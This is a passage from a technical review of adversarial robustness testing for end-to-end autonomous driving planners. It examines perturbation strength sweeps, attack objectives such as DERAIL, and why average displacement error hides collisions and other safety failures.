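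A search can overestimate the critical strength but can't underestimate it. In scene B, the search found a damaging perturbation at 4/255, so the critical strength is no higher than that, but it may have missed a weaker one at 2/255. For the same reason, the measured share of scenes over the budget may be too low but never too high.

Few studies report anything like this for each case. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) comes close by listing outcomes at successive intensities for each kind of camera disturbance, so readers can see where passes turn into failures. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) plots curves for a planner that receives a list of traffic elements such as traffic lights. The paper varies the severity of depth errors, missed elements and false detections separately, which is sensible because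 these errors have no common unit. However, the curves show NAVSIM's extended score, not displacement.

### Slopes, thresholds and plateaus

The slope at small strengths shows how sensitive the plan is to ordinary small errors. In scene A, the plan moves by 0.1 m for each level of pixel change up to 4/255. Testers should not extend that line to larger strengths, where the plan in scene A moves less than the line predicts and the output of a planner that selects among candidates could jump. They should calculate slopes from the numbers rather than by eye, because a straight line curves upwards on a plot where the strength doubles at each step along the axis.

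*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* contains one of the more detailed recent sweeps for measured displacement. The table shows UniAD's results with and without the paper's adaptation method, under the five noise levels described earlier combined with motion blur. The error is the average for 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

| Noise in position and heading | Error | Collisions | Error with adaptation | Collisions with adaptation |
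|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 m | 0.29% | 0.94 m | 0.28% |
| 0.2 m, 0.5° | 1.62 m | 0.85% | 1.14 m | 0.23% |
| 0.5 m, 1° | 1.85 m | 1.22% | 1.19 m | 0.29% |
| 1 m, 2° | 1.68 m | 1.30% | 1.25 m | 0.32% |
| 2 m, 5° | 2.30 m | 1.75% | 2.25 m | 1.43% |
| 4 m, 10° | 4.05 m | 2.68% | 4.06 m | 1.43% |

Without adaptation, even the weakest noise level raises the error by 72%. The test always applies position noise and blur together, so blur may cause much of this increase. The error then falls as the noise increases from 0.5 to 1 m, while collisions keep rising. Random noise can produce such a fall because a stronger error may happen to push the plan back towards the human path. In a worst-case search, the same fall would point to a mistake.

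The adapted planner's error hardly changes up to 1 m and 2°, then almost doubles at the next level. The method adjusts the planner by comparing the position it predicted for the car with the position measured a moment later. A plausible reason for the jump is that this comparison becomes useless when the measurement is badly wrong. Part of the jump may also result from the spacing of the levels, because the heading noise grows by a factor of 2.5 at that step, more than at any other.

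Averaging over the strength levels would hide the shape of the curve. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests planners at three severities of darkness, fog, snow and other disturbances, but its main tables give only the average of the three. UniAD's average error rises from 0.66 m on clean inputs to 0.84 m in darkness. That could mean a moderate increase at every severity, or almost no change at two and a large jump at the third.

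A plateau is harder to interpret than a threshold because it can come from the planner, the scenes or the search for the perturbation. The plan may already have moved to the most distant candidate, or the planner may cap its speed and steering. A curve of collision rates also levels off once every scene with another vehicle within reach has ended in a collision. But a search also produces a plateau if it has too few steps or follows an objective that has little to do with the measured result. To check whether the search is the cause, testers can rerun the largest strengths with more steps and different objectives, and count how many values in the perturbation have reached the limit.

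### How a planner jumps between candidates

The jumps in scenes B and C are what we would expect from a planner that scores a list of candidate paths and selects the best one. Let $m$ be the gap between the scores of the selected candidate and a rival. If a perturbation of strength $\varepsilon$ can change any score by at most $K\varepsilon$, the selected candidate can lose at most $K\varepsilon$ and the rival can gain at most the same amount. The rival can therefore overtake it only if

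$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{m}{2K}$$

With scores of 0.62 and 0.60 and a $K$ of 0.004 per pixel level, this gives 2.5 levels. Below that strength, the planner can't switch to this rival.

*Off the Rails* derives the same condition but wrongly states it as a strength at which a switch is certain. The derivation assumes that both scores change by the maximum amount in the directions that help the attacker, but a single perturbation may not be able to do both. A small gap between scores therefore makes an early jump possible but doesn't guarantee one.

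The size of a jump depends on how far the new path is from the one it replaces. In a list of thousands of paths, the two highest-scoring ones may be almost identical, so the first switch could move the plan by a few centimetres, and only a later switch might put the car in the next lane. Some planners also adjust their candidate paths to the scene before scoring them, so their plans can drift a little between jumps.

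### Four planners and four attack objectives

*Off the Rails* attacks four planners of this kind on NAVSIM, using half of the test set's 136 driving logs. DiffusionDrive refines and scores 20 candidate paths. The other three planners are versions of GTRS. GTRS-DP has 4,096 candidates, GTRS-Aug 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384. GTRS-DP scores each candidate only on how closely it resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether it would collide, leave the road or fail other safety checks.

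In the main comparison, every search may change the front camera's pixels by up to 8/255, but the searches have different objectives:

- Training loss: make the planner do badly at what it learned in training, which includes labelling the road and detecting vehicles as well as matching the human path.
- Denoising loss: disrupt the training task of planners that produce a path by gradually removing noise from it. This objective comes from DP-Attacker, an attack on robot controllers.
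- Image features: move the network's internal description of the image as far as possible from the clean one.
- Unsafe behaviour: make the car drive far ahead without swerving, drift sideways, or slow down abruptly. The paper calls this attack DERAIL and weights the three aims within one objective.

The collision rates were:

| Planner | Clean | Training loss | Denoising loss | Image features | Unsafe behaviour |
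|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 17.9% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

Changing the objective from training loss to unsafe behaviour raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 9% to 38% with no increase in perturbation strength. A tester who had tried only the training loss would have concluded that perturbations hardly affect GTRS-Dense's collision rate. The training loss probably gave weak results partly because a search can increase it by making the network mislabel the road, without moving the planned path.

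Under the attack on image features, GTRS-Dense collided less often than it did on clean images, but its average PDM score fell from 0.83 to 0.67, mainly because the share of plans that left the road rose from 1% to 10%. Collision rate alone would not have shown this harm, possibly because plans that leave the road can miss cars they would otherwise have hit.

The paper also compares the attacks' search directions by calculating the cosine similarity between each attack's gradient and the gradient of a separate objective that measures collisions. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. On two driving logs, the average similarities were 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL, but −0.02 and −0.07 for the denoising loss.

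DERAIL isn't the worst case for collisions either, because its three aims conflict, and a planner can't both drive far ahead and brake. In a separate test on fewer scenes, removing the braking aim raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 48.7% to 57.0%, while removing the forward aim instead lowered it to 17.7%. A tester who wants the highest collision rate can run a separate search for each aim and keep the worst result for each scene.

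The objective may also account for some of GTRS-Dense's apparent robustness. According to the paper's appendix, the search on GTRS planners follows an average of the candidates weighted only by their scores for human resemblance. GTRS-Dense also uses safety scores to choose among candidates, so the search may have targeted the wrong scores. GTRS-Dense also has the longest list of candidates and the lowest collision rate under DERAIL, the opposite of what we would expect if crowded lists made planners easier to attack.

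DERAIL's 100% success rate on all four planners is much less informative than the collision rates. The paper counts an attack as successful if the PDM score falls by any amount. The published success rates are multiples of 1/70, while the test set has thousands of scenes, so the paper probably averages the score over each driving log before comparing. A perturbation with no real effect would succeed about half the time by chance, and the random-texture patches in the same paper had success rates between 42% and 55%. The 100% rate therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that a perturbation of 8/255 changed the selected path in every scene.

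The effect of a perturbation of strength 8/255 can also depend on which camera is perturbed, so the camera should be reported with the strength. In a smaller comparison, DERAIL produced similar collision rates for DiffusionDrive when it perturbed the front, left and right cameras (44.3%, 41.2% and 41.4%). For GTRS-DP, the corresponding rates were 54.1%, 25.4% and 18.9%, compared with 14.7% on clean images.

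The paper has no baseline with random pixel noise, but its transfer test is a rough substitute. The test optimises a single perturbation across all of one planner's input images, then applies it to another planner. A perturbation made for GTRS-Aug raised that planner's collision rate from 11.4% to 30.4%, while those made for GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense raised it only to 15.2%. Most of the effect therefore came from tuning the perturbation to the planner. Perturbations had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners.

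### Does the plateau belong to the planner or to the search?

*Off the Rails* includes one strength sweep, for DERAIL on GTRS-Aug:

| Strength | Collisions | Left the road | Average PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 2/255 | 30.4% | 25.3% | 0.48 |
| 4/255 | 44.9% | 39.2% | 0.31 |
| 8/255 | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.25 |
| 16/255 | 54.4% | 45.6% | 0.23 |
| 32/255 | 54.4% | 46.8% | 0.22 |

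The paper's sweep starts at 2/255. The zero row comes from another of its tables, which appears to cover the same scenes.

Most of the increase in collision rate occurs at low strengths, where the sweep tested few values. The rate rises by about 9.5 percentage points per pixel level (1/255) up to 2/255, 7.3 between 2/255 and 4/255, and only 1.4 between 4/255 and 8/255. If the planner has a threshold, it is probably at or below 2/255. A run at 1/255 would have been more informative than the one at 32/255.

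The paper concludes that collisions level off at moderate strengths. However, the search took 20 steps of 2/255 at every strength, so a pixel could move by at most 40/255. That is more than enough to reach a limit of 8/255, but to reach 32/255 a pixel has to move in the same direction for at least 16 of the 20 steps, so the search could hardly use the larger limit.

The search certainly missed collisions at 32/255. The 50-step search at 8/255, discussed earlier, found a collision rate of 60.8%, and the worst-case rate can't fall as perturbation strength increases, so it must be at least 60.8% at 32/255. The plateau at 54.4% is therefore at least partly due to the search missing collisions. A lack of vehicles to hit doesn't explain the plateau, because a version of DERAIL made GTRS-DP collide in 70.9% of what appear to be the same scenes.

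Using a single perturbation for all images cut GTRS-DP's PDM score by 75.6%, slightly more than the 73.8% from searching on each image separately. If both had the same strength limit, this also suggests that the per-image search missed more damaging perturbations, since it could have chosen the shared one.

GTRS-Aug may still have a plateau above 60.8%. Finding it would take another sweep with at least 50 steps, several random starts, and a step size of a quarter of the limit at every strength.

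The number of scenes is another weakness. The appendix estimates 3,000 to 5,000 usable scenes in the whole test set but doesn't state how many the sweep covers. The percentages are consistent with 79 scenes, of which 30.4% is 24, 50.6% is 40, and 54.4% is 43. The 44.9% at 4/255 corresponds to 35.5 scenes, which is possible because NAVSIM counts a collision with a static object as half.

With 79 scenes, a collision rate near 50% has a standard error of

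$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{79}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 11 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because neighbouring scenes in a driving log show much the same traffic. The rise from 11.4% to 44.9% is far too large to be chance. The rise from 50.6% to 54.4% is a net change of three scenes and says almost nothing about how the planner would do in other traffic. The argument about missed collisions doesn't depend on this uncertainty, as it compares results on the same scenes.

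### Measuring strength by visibility

Some attacks don't add a limited change to each pixel, so their strength can't be measured in pixel levels. Adversarial Flow Matching, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, uses a generative network to compress the image into a short numerical code. It changes this code and one step of the process that turns the code back into an image, each by up to 0.03. This limit doesn't correspond to a fixed number of pixel levels, because its effect depends on the network and the image.

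The study therefore measures how visible the change is in the finished image. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the clean and perturbed images, and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and measures the distance between its internal features, so 0 means no difference. In daytime scenes, the attacks on SimLingo gave these results:

| Attack | Plan shift | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
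|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.79 m | 95.5% | 0.795 | 0.346 |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 3.36 m | 87.1% | 0.961 | 0.074 |
| FGSM | 2.64 m | 79.5% | 0.745 | 0.407 |
| PerC-AL (colour changes) | 2.21 m | 71.4% | 0.973 | 0.089 |
| DiffAttack (generative) | 1.70 m | 60.0% | 0.939 | 0.110 |
| NCF (colour changes) | 0.98 m | 32.3% | 0.917 | 0.219 |

An attack succeeds here if it causes a collision, a departure from the road or a lane deviation beyond a set limit. Adversarial Flow Matching has the best LPIPS value, but PerC-AL's images are closer to the originals by SSIM, so which attack is least visible depends on the measure.

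The table compares the attacks at one setting each. PGD moved the plan twice as far as Adversarial Flow Matching, but its changes to the input were much more visible. A weaker PGD attack might have matched Adversarial Flow Matching on both measures. Running every attack at several strengths and plotting plan shift against LPIPS would show whether it does.

Zeng and colleagues run a strength sweep only for their own attack. As the perturbation limit rises, the success rate and LPIPS rise and SSIM falls. Beyond the limit used in their other experiments, they report only marginal gains in success and a noticeable loss of image quality. For the sweep, they plot the success rate and not the plan shift, which they measure in their other open-loop tests. A success rate close to 90% has little room left to grow, so the levelling off doesn't show that the plan has stopped shifting.

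The choice of result on the vertical axis can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In a closed-loop test on ten Bench2Drive routes, with a perturbed image in every tenth frame, NCF cut SimLingo's route completion to 0%, against 17.3% for Adversarial Flow Matching. But under NCF the car stood still on all ten routes and hit nothing, while under Adversarial Flow Matching it had an average off-road rate of 40.1% and 1.5 collisions per route. In the open-loop test, NCF shifted the plan less than any other attack. When a car is about to pull away, its clean plan covers only a short distance, so a shift of about a metre may be enough to keep it from starting.

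## What an average displacement error hides

To compute a published ADE, the tester usually averages the distances over the waypoints of each plan, then averages the results over all scenes. Both steps discard information about safety. This loss is often worse in a perturbation test than in an ordinary accuracy test, because a perturbation can leave most plans unchanged and ruin a few.

### Two planners with the same average

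Suppose a tester perturbs the input in 100 scenes. Planner A is off by 0.5 m in every scene. Planner B is off by 0.2 m in 95 scenes and by 6.2 m in the other five. B's errors add up to $95\times0.2+5\times6.2=50$ m, so both planners have a mean error of 0.5 m. Most of their other figures differ:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Median | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| 90th percentile | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
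| 99th percentile | 0.5 m | 6.2 m |
| Mean of the five worst scenes | 0.5 m | 6.2 m |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.5 m | 1.4 m |
| Share of scenes above 0.9 m | 0% | 5% |

The 0.9 m limit is the clearance on each side of a 1.7 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane. If the errors are sideways, B leaves its lane in five scenes and A never does. B would still look better on the median and the 90th percentile.

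The table omits the 95th percentile because B's value depends on the software. One common method takes the 95th-smallest value, 0.2 m. NumPy, a widely used calculation library, interpolates between the 95th and 96th values by default and returns 0.5 m, the same as for A.

The two columns could also describe one planner before and after a perturbation. Its mean error would not have risen, although five plans would now be 6 m off.

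A mean of 0.5 m puts only a loose limit on the number of failures. Errors can't be negative, so anywhere from 0 to 55 of the 100 scenes could have errors above 0.9 m. A small test can also miss the failures entirely. If planner B fails in 5% of the scenes in some kind of traffic, a test on 20 random scenes from that traffic has a 36% chance of including no failures, and B's mean error would then be 0.2 m.

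Planner B can be safer than planner A in a narrow lane. After the earlier deductions for steering and localisation errors, a car 1.9 m wide in a 3 m lane has a sideways displacement budget of only 0.25 m. On that road, A exceeds the budget in every scene and B in only five. The share of failures therefore has to be calculated using each scene's own displacement-error budget.

### What gets lost inside a single scene

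The simplest thing ADE hides is the direction of the error. A plan that stays 1 m behind the human driver has the same ADE and FDE as one that stays 1 m to the left. At 10 m/s, the first plan makes the car only a tenth of a second late. The second puts the side of a 1.7 m wide car 10 cm over the line, if the human drove in the centre of a 3.5 m lane. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting lengthwise and sideways errors separately.

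Averaging over the plan also hides brief errors. A four-second plan with eight waypoints might swerve 1.6 m to one side at the fifth waypoint, be 0.4 m off at the fourth and sixth, and otherwise follow the human path exactly. Its ADE is 0.3 m and its FDE is 0. A plan that runs a steady 0.3 m to one side has the same ADE and a worse FDE, although it stays well inside the lane.

Real plans do go wrong in the middle. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generating network, in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM. They placed the car's outline at each planned waypoint and checked whether it overlapped another road user at that moment. The overlap rate was 1.2% at the first waypoint, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the last one. For waypoints after a simulation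 run ended, they used the other road users' final positions, so the late figures are less reliable. Still, FDE would have left out the part of the plan where most of the overlaps occurred.

The remedy keeps the last waypoint fixed and smooths the ones before it. It changed the ADE of VaVAM's plans by only 3 cm, but the share of waypoints that broke limits on acceleration, jerk or turning fell from 44% to 0%. The planner's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. Judged by ADE alone, the plans would have seemed practically the same.

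A plan that crashes can also have a lower displacement error than a safe manoeuvre. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide road and the human driver passes it on the left. At eight waypoints, the human path is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 m to the left of a straight line through the box.

| Plan | ADE | FDE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the box, like the human | 0 m | 0 m | Passes |
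| Straight on | 0.75 m | 0 m | Hits the box |
| Right of the box, by the same distances | 1.5 m | 0 m | Passes |

The plan that hits the box has half the error of the plan that passes it on the side the recorded driver didn't take. More data won't necessarily correct this. If half the recorded drivers pass on each side, all three plans have an average ADE of 0.75 m, and the plan that hits the box has the lowest mean squared error.

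Measuring how far the plan shifts doesn't solve this problem. A perturbation that moves the plan from the left of the box to the right shifts it by 1.5 m and may be harmless, while one that straightens the plan shifts it by only 0.75 m but causes a collision.

### Small errors that cause collisions

Perception scores have the same averaging problem. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for planner inputs that score well on these measures but still cause a collision. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. Each planner received a list of nearby cars, and the search could delete a car from the list or change its position and heading.

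The search starts from a failure and makes the input error smaller. It first deletes one car from the list for the whole drive. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the period in which the car is missing until the collision only just happens. It then restores some of the missing detections at random, with small position and heading errors. It keeps a change only if the perception score improves and the planner still fails.

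The table shows the failures from searches designed to maximise the nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in the detected boxes, such as their position and heading. A perfect set of detections scores 1. The table does not always include the highest-scoring failure. In the second scenario, a search that also penalised long gaps in detection found one that scored 0.96.

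| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in the same lane | 148 | 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | under 0.01 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 22 | 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn at a T-junction | 27 | 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | 1 | 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

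In the left turn, one missed detection and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a collision. The errors were concentrated at the moments when the test car was close to the car it would hit, and the search barely perturbed the other cars. Averaging over all cars and all moments dilutes these errors. Most of the failures scored above the 99th percentile of a real detector's scores on nuScenes.

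These failures are probably rare. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. That rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. But when they randomly changed the damaging inputs, the collisions soon disappeared, so each failure covers only a small region of possible inputs. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the total probability of all these regions. The other cars followed fixed paths and couldn't react, although the researchers saw little difference from full simulation in these scenarios.

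In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar search with more realistic perception errors. EMPERROR is a generative network that reproduces the mistakes of a particular object detector, including missed, misplaced and duplicate objects. The search adjusts the network's internal variables to bring the plan closer to another road user. Each variable may move at most one, two or three standard deviations from its typical value, which keeps the mistakes plausible. The planner is a small network that imitates human drivers and plans three seconds ahead on nuScenes.

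The ADE, FDE and clean collision rate in the table come from the real detectors' output. "Typical" means EMPERROR's most likely errors before the search.

| Detector | ADE | FDE | Collisions, clean | Typical | Search within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 1.23 m | 2.59 m | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 1.25 m | 2.63 m | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
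| StreamPETR | 1.27 m | 2.67 m | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

With BEVFormer, the collision rate rose by 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%. Hanselmann and colleagues don't report ADE or FDE during the search, but the average might not have shown the increase clearly anyway. The additional collisions affect 2.84% of the scenes. If only the plans for those scenes had changed, and the error of each had grown by 2 m, the mean ADE would have risen by less than 6 cm.

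The input errors in the successful attacks were no larger than the detector's own errors on the same recordings, which makes the result more worrying than a collision caused by a grossly wrong object list. However, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The search mostly made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly, and if it brakes hard in traffic, the recorded car behind may hit the planned car where a real driver would have slowed down.

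In closed-loop simulation, low displacement can even go with more collisions. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues compared VaVAM's plans with human paths and found a median displacement of 1.2 m in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in runs that the car completed. This doesn't mean that imitating humans causes crashes, because plans in dense, slow traffic cover less ground and so tend to have smaller errors, while the traffic leaves more obstacles to hit. A car that crashes early also has less time to drift from the recorded route. Schumann and colleagues' attack on a predictor is harder to dismiss, since 72% of the turning car's paths ended on a collision course while the ADE stayed at 0.123 m.

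### Large errors with uncertain consequences

*Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* reports one of the largest displacement errors in this literature. An automated car followed another vehicle at about 17.6 m/s and used Trajectron++ to forecast that vehicle's path. A one-step gradient perturbation of the predictor's map image raised the forecast's ADE from 1.97 to 26.52 m and led to the abrupt stop mentioned earlier.

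The perturbation in this example was far outside any realistic limit. It had a size of 20, while the study gives the range of the map image's values as 1, and the software didn't clip the perturbed values to the normal range. In another example, changes of only 0.025 raised the ADE from 1.34 to about 4.8 m. The study doesn't report what the planner would have done with that forecast.

The planner's design also makes the stop more abrupt than it would be on a road. The planner heads for a goal, keeps at least 15 units away from the predicted position of the other vehicle, and moves at most 16.5 units per step in each direction. It has no limit on how quickly its speed can change, so it can plan to go from 17.6 m/s to a standstill immediately. Even braking at 8 m/s², a real car would need about 19 m to stop. The study's simulation doesn't include a vehicle behind the car, so the claim that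 one might run into it is an inference.

The size of the forecast error is therefore a poor measure of the danger here. Once the planner has decided to stop, another 10 m of error may change nothing, and the harm depends on whether anyone is following.

Most of the papers reviewed in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* rely on ADE and FDE, which do not show the consequences of an error, although measures such as collision rate and off-road rate were available. According to the survey, a large ADE does not necessarily mean a collision, and FDE does not measure the shape of the path. In one of Schumann and colleagues' results, a perturbation raised the ADE to 4 m but reduced the number of forecast collisions.

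In some tests, a large displacement is the correct response. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares a planner's path in the original scene with its path after a pedestrian is removed. If the path without the pedestrian would pass too close to where the pedestrian stands, the planner should take a different path when the pedestrian is there. A displacement of zero then means the planner ignores the pedestrian. The study therefore measures the difference between the two paths' safety scores as well as the distance between the paths.

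### Asking whether a displacement adds a threat

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes FluidTest, a method that compares a planned path with the human driver's recorded path and checks whether the difference introduces an additional threat. A planner passes if it deviates safely, no matter how far.

The test uses 151 scenes from a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving situations. The researchers removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future, scenes in which the human driver held a constant speed, and scenes with serious camera errors. Annotators see both paths projected onto the camera images and answer yes, no or not sure.

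Software then classifies each threat under one of 32 headings, based on California's official driver's handbook. A vision-language model proposes the threats, and a second program checks them against decision graphs, which require evidence such as the state of a traffic light or an overlap with a parked car. A third program reviews the result. Human reviewers decide the cases where the software abstains.

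The results for three planners were:

| Planner | ADE over 5 s | No added threat of any kind | No collision threat | No driving-quality fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 35% | 83% | 67% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 47% | 84% | 72% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 49% | 91% | 71% |

Poutine had the lowest displacement error, but its plans added a collision threat in 65% of the scenes (about 26). RAP had the highest error, 18 cm above Poutine's, but added a threat in only about 14 scenes, the fewest of any planner. The full order of the planners is less convincing than this contrast, because Poutine's and VMA's errors differ by only 2 cm, and VMA's and RAP's threat counts differ by only about three scenes.

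The most common faults in the 65% concern driving quality, such as crawling, drifting sideways or changing lanes for no reason, so the figure is not a crash rate. Even a "collision threat" can be a path toward an object that the car would reach only after the plan ends.

Five people labelled Poutine's plans, three of them researchers on the project. The three researchers agreed in 79.31% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysis leaves out scenes labelled "not sure", which probably raises the figure. The other two annotators were less consistent, and two of the researchers had also produced noisier labels until they received more examples. Sun and colleagues conclude that people can learn the task, but they haven't yet trained a group of outsiders to test this.

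They also argue that added threats identify difficult scenes more reliably than displacement error. RAP's plans added a threat in 63 of the 151 scenes, and Poutine's did so in 46 of those 63, or 73%. The 10% of scenes with the highest ADE for each planner overlapped by only 56%. But larger groups overlap more by chance. Poutine added threats in 80 scenes overall, so random selections of 63 and 80 scenes would share about 33, not far below the 46 observed. The worst 10% by ADE is only 16 scenes per planner. Random selections of that size would share fewer than two scenes, but the planners shared nine. By this standard, ADE did well at finding scenes that are hard for both planners.

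Displacement error was more informative in other parts of the study too. For a single planner, threats became more common as the error grew, and the link weakened only in comparisons between different planners. ADE over five seconds and FDE tracked threats better than ADE over three seconds, since many mistakes become visible only late in the plan. All three measures tracked threats better than the dataset's own score from human raters, and 40% of the plans in the highest band of that score still added a threat.

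Testers could adapt FluidTest, which doesn't perturb anything, by showing annotators the clean and perturbed plans and asking whether the perturbation added a threat. Labelling took about seven seconds per scene on average, so an annotator could label 151 scenes in less than 20 minutes. A sweep over six perturbation strengths would take each annotator about two hours, which is feasible for a final check but not for every step of a search.

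### When displacement error is enough

The main advantage of displacement error is that it needs only two paths, without a map, the positions of other road users or a list of possible dangers. Collision checks need all the objects in the scene, and FluidTest needs people or a trained model. A large displacement can also draw attention to a failure that the tester did not know to look for and that no safety check covers.

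Displacement also changes smoothly, while a collision check jumps from no to yes. A gradient search can therefore use displacement, which also reveals drift long before the car would hit anything. In a small test, it can be the only measure that changes. If a perturbation causes a collision in one scene in a hundred, a test on 50 scenes has a 61% chance of producing no collisions, but the plans may shift measurably in all 50. Wang and colleagues describe open-loop tests as fast and reproducible, though they cite earlier work that found no reliable correlation between ADE or FDE and closed-loop driving scores.

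A sufficiently small displacement can even support a conclusion about safety. For a plan with $T$ waypoints and shifts $d_1,\dots,d_T$ from the clean plan,

$$\max_t d_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t \;=\; T\,\bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the average shift. If the average is 0.1 m over six waypoints, no waypoint has moved by more than 0.6 m. If the clean plan keeps more than that distance from the lane edges and every object, the shift can't use up the whole margin at any waypoint, although changes of heading and the movement between waypoints need some extra room. With Alpamayo's 64 waypoints, the same average allows a shift of 6.4 m at a single waypoint. Reporting the largest shift directly is much more useful than deriving it from the average.

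Displacement error is therefore adequate for finding sensitive inputs, for comparing versions of the same planner, and for confirming that plans hardly move at all. It isn't adequate for ranking different planners by safety or for calling an attack dangerous. For those purposes, a published ADE needs other figures beside it:

- **Across scenes:** the median, the mean of the worst 5%, the largest error, and the share of scenes over their own displacement-error budget.
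- **Within a plan:** the largest sideways error on each side, the lengthwise error with its sign, and the error at each time step. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports displacement and collision rate at every half second up to six seconds.
- **Reference paths:** the clean error, the perturbed error and the plan shift.
- **Consequences:** collisions, departures from the road and the smallest distance to any object, for both the clean and the perturbed plan.

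The last group should include the number of scenes that changed from pass to fail and the number that changed from fail to pass. If three of 100 clean plans and three of the 100 perturbed plans collide, the perturbation may have changed no outcomes, or it may have prevented three collisions and caused three others.

Some safety measures also change before a collision occurs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* calculates how hard a car must brake to stop 2 m short of a pedestrian. For a speed $v$ and a distance $d$ of more than 2.5 m, the required deceleration is

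$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-2)}$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian 22 m ahead must brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop 2 m short. If a perturbation delays braking by one second, the distance falls to 12 m and the car must brake at 5 m/s², which is hard braking. A collision check would record no difference as long as the car still stops in time.

The attack objective should match the result the tester wants to report. A search for the largest displacement can use the whole perturbation budget to move a car along an empty lane. DERAIL's much higher collision rates at the same pixel limit show how much the objective matters. Testers who want to report both displacement and collisions should run a separate search for each and measure both results in every search.

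## Checking the result when the car acts on its own plans

A car usually follows only the first part of a plan before the planner makes a new one from the car's new position. The new plan may correct an error or repeat it, and other road users may have reacted to the car. The displacement of a single plan therefore doesn't determine where the car ends up.

### Errors that settle and errors that grow

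Suppose a perturbation adds 0.1 m of leftward error in every planning cycle, and the planner removes a fraction $k$ of the offset the car already has. The offset after $n$ cycles, $e_n$, starts at zero and follows

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n + 0.1$$

The offset $e$ stops growing when the planner removes as much as the perturbation adds. At that point $k\,e = 0.1$, so the offset settles at $0.1/k$.

| Fraction removed ($k$) | 1 cycle | 5 cycles | 10 cycles | 20 cycles | 50 cycles | Limit |
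|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 m | 0.19 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.1 | 0.10 m | 0.41 m | 0.65 m | 0.88 m | 0.99 m | 1.0 m |
| 0 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 5.00 m | none |

An open-loop test that measures the 0.1 m gives all three planners the same result. With $k = 0.5$, a car with 0.9 m of clearance on each side, as in the earlier examples, never comes near the line. It crosses the line in the 22nd cycle with $k = 0.1$ and in the tenth with $k = 0$.

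Whether the error changes direction over time matters as much as $k$. If the 0.1 m goes to a random side in each cycle, the typical offset settles at $0.1/\sqrt{k(2-k)}$, which is 0.23 m for $k = 0.1$. If it always goes to the same side, the offset settles at 1.0 m, more than four times as far. This may explain why drifting disturbances did more damage than independent ones in *Shift & Drift*. A closed-loop test should therefore include a perturbation that keeps pushing in the same direction.

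A real planner's $k$ isn't constant. It can be high on a straight road and low in a junction. It can even become negative if the car reaches positions that are rare in the training data and the planner makes larger errors there. The offset then grows faster and faster.

### Does displacement error predict driving?

Most studies of this question have tested planners with clean inputs. Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, and found no meaningful correlation between ADE or FDE and closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues note that the winning method in the open-loop part of the 2023 nuPlan challenge drove poorly in closed loop.

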